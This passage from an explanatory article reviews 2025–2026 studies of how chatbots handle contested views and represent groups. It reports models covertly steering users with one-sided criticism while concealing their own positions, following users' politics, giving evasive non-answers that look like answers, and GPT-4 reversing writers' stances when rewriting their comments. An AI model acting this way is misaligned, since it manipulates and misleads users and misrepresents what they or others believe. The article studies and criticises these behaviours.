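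Developers can train models to do better on these tests. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts with rewards for balanced framing and substantive help. Its even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent, and its score for consistent tone rose from 21 to 62. Instructions alone achieved less. Anthropic's published prompt on even-handedness made Claude models' tone more consistent but their answers less helpful by about the same amount.

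### Silence about an opinion and silence about a group

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not to steer users towards an agenda. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information and neutral terms on political questions, and for the best case for most viewpoints if a user requests it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions, much as professionals who deal with the public keep theirs to themselves. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either document. They suggest that the models' silence on religion is an unplanned result of training.

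Neither set of rules gives a model a reason to be vague about what other people think. A model can decline to give its opinion on whether abortion is wrong, but what evangelical Christians think about abortion is a factual question about a group. The model can answer it well without taking a side, by reporting what most evangelicals believe, roughly how many disagree and what reasons each side gives.

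A cautious model may answer both questions with the same sentence, such as "People hold a range of views on this issue". That is true of almost any group, so readers can't tell from it whether the group is nearly unanimous or evenly split. Unlike a false refusal, it also looks like an answer. Even-handedness tests would not catch the problem if the model were equally vague about both sides.

### Advice that leans

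A chatbot's ability to argue either side on request is also weak evidence of how it gives advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software and the authority of AI systems. They made each model choose between two answers six times per question and treated its usual choice as its own position. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for an assigned side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, and to advise a user who faced the decision personally.

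Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favour the position that the tested model had chosen. If $s_+$ is the score when the user leans towards that position and $s_-$ is the score when the user leans against it, then

$$m = \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2} .$$

The value $m$ reflects the model's own position, and $d$ reflects how much its replies shift with the user's lean. If the replies score 4 and −4, $m$ is 0 and $d$ is 4, so the replies depend entirely on the user's lean. If they score 3 and 1, $m$ is 2 and $d$ is 1, so they mostly reflect the model's own position, whatever the user thinks.

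When assigned a side, all six models argued for it at nearly full strength, with an average $d$ of 3.87 and an $m$ near zero. In the other conversations, they differed from one another. The table describes how they discussed public policy questions with a user who leaned one way, while the percentages cover all five subjects.

| Model | Behaviour on public policy | Replies that only criticise the user's side | Of these, replies that state a view as the model's own |
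|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Usually reaches no verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | Tends towards its own position | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Follows the user | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Follows the user | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Usually reaches no verdict | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | Follows the user | 13% | 6% |

The replies were one-sidedly critical 46 percent of the time when the user leaned against the model's position, and 16 percent of the time when the user leaned towards it. Overall, 85 percent of the critical replies did not present any view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering.

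Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5 were the two models that usually gave no verdict on policy, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions, so it had clear preferences that it usually left unstated. Claude took a strong position on only 4 percent, so it mostly lacked clear preferences. Although Ministral followed users most closely, a probe could still identify the model's own position from its internal activity with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent. Pushing the activity toward the opposite position reversed the advice in two of the three open models.

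A model's forced choice predicted which users it would criticise, so the choice measures something that affects users. It doesn't prove that the model has anything like a conviction, and may only show which answer the model is more likely to produce.

Models that follow the user's politics create a different problem for representing groups. A conservative who asks Ministral about student debt would mostly read conservative arguments, and a liberal would mostly read liberal ones. A paired test would not detect this problem because the model treats both sides symmetrically. But neither user would learn how the other side sees the dispute, and both could conclude that the arguments favour their own side.

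### Losing a writer's values in a rewrite

Some users ask a chatbot to improve what they have written, which means it speaks for them. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) reports a three-stage study of this with 465 people in India and the United States. In the first stage, 234 of them wrote comments in hostile online discussions of same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote the comments to be more constructive. Other participants wrote comments and chose their own instructions for GPT-4, which brought the total to 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

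The researchers used a standard psychological list to classify the values in each comment. GPT-4 weakened conservative values, such as tradition and security, and strengthened benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others. It also often changed the writer's position, especially when the writer opposed same-sex marriage or Islam. One person wrote that same-sex marriage would affect India's heritage and culture. GPT-4 changed this to a claim that legalising it "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage".

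A request for a constructive comment justifies removing insults, but not reversing the argument. When other participants compared the versions, those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam found the human comments closer to their own values, while supporters preferred GPT-4's. An online forum that offered such rewriting to everyone would therefore make opponents look fewer and milder than they are.

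GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may preserve a writer's position better. GPT-4 also labelled the values, so its biases could have affected the measurement. But the readers' preferences don't depend on those labels, and they support the same conclusion.

### Whether groups recognise themselves

A chatbot can pass a test of equal treatment while misrepresenting every group, for example by drawing equally crude caricatures of Democrats and Republicans. Testing accuracy requires a correct answer to compare against, which is easiest to find for doctrine and law. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, cites a benchmark on seven schools of Islamic jurisprudence in which the best model was right 68 percent of the time. Even a model that answered every legal question correctly might not accurately report how many Muslims follow a particular ruling.

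Members of a group can judge things that an answer key leaves out, such as whether a description gives their real reasons, but few studies ask them to. The closest large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 7,434 American participants. They stated their position on an issue such as abortion or gun control, read an AI answer to a question about it, and rated the answer on approval, bias, fairness and whether it included their view. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry.

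The researchers call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. Answers with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10 percent below their approval of answers written entirely from their own side. Partisans evidently don't need a chatbot to agree with them, which weakens the commercial case for models that take the user's side.

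The models' ordinary answers were less balanced. On average, the liberal side approved more of the answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick, but not those from Grok 4.1. This varied by issue, and on a few issues conservatives approved more of most models' answers. A liberal lean in ordinary answers would be consistent with the large survey errors for Republicans, but the two findings may have different causes, because a reader can dislike an accurate answer.

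Even this study doesn't quite show whether people recognise themselves in chatbots' portrayals of them. The ratings for approval, fairness and inclusion rose and fell together, so participants who said an answer included their view may just have liked it. They also judged answers about issues, not descriptions of people like them. Stray and colleagues mention an earlier study, with 1,208 participants, that measured the share of the main perspectives on an issue that an answer included. But an answer can include a perspective in a form its supporters would reject.

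A more direct test would have a chatbot describe, for example, what Catholics think about contraception, then ask Catholics whether the description fits them and the Catholics they know. Researchers would also need survey percentages, because devout Catholics might approve of a description that reports only the Church's teaching and leaves out Catholics who disagree.
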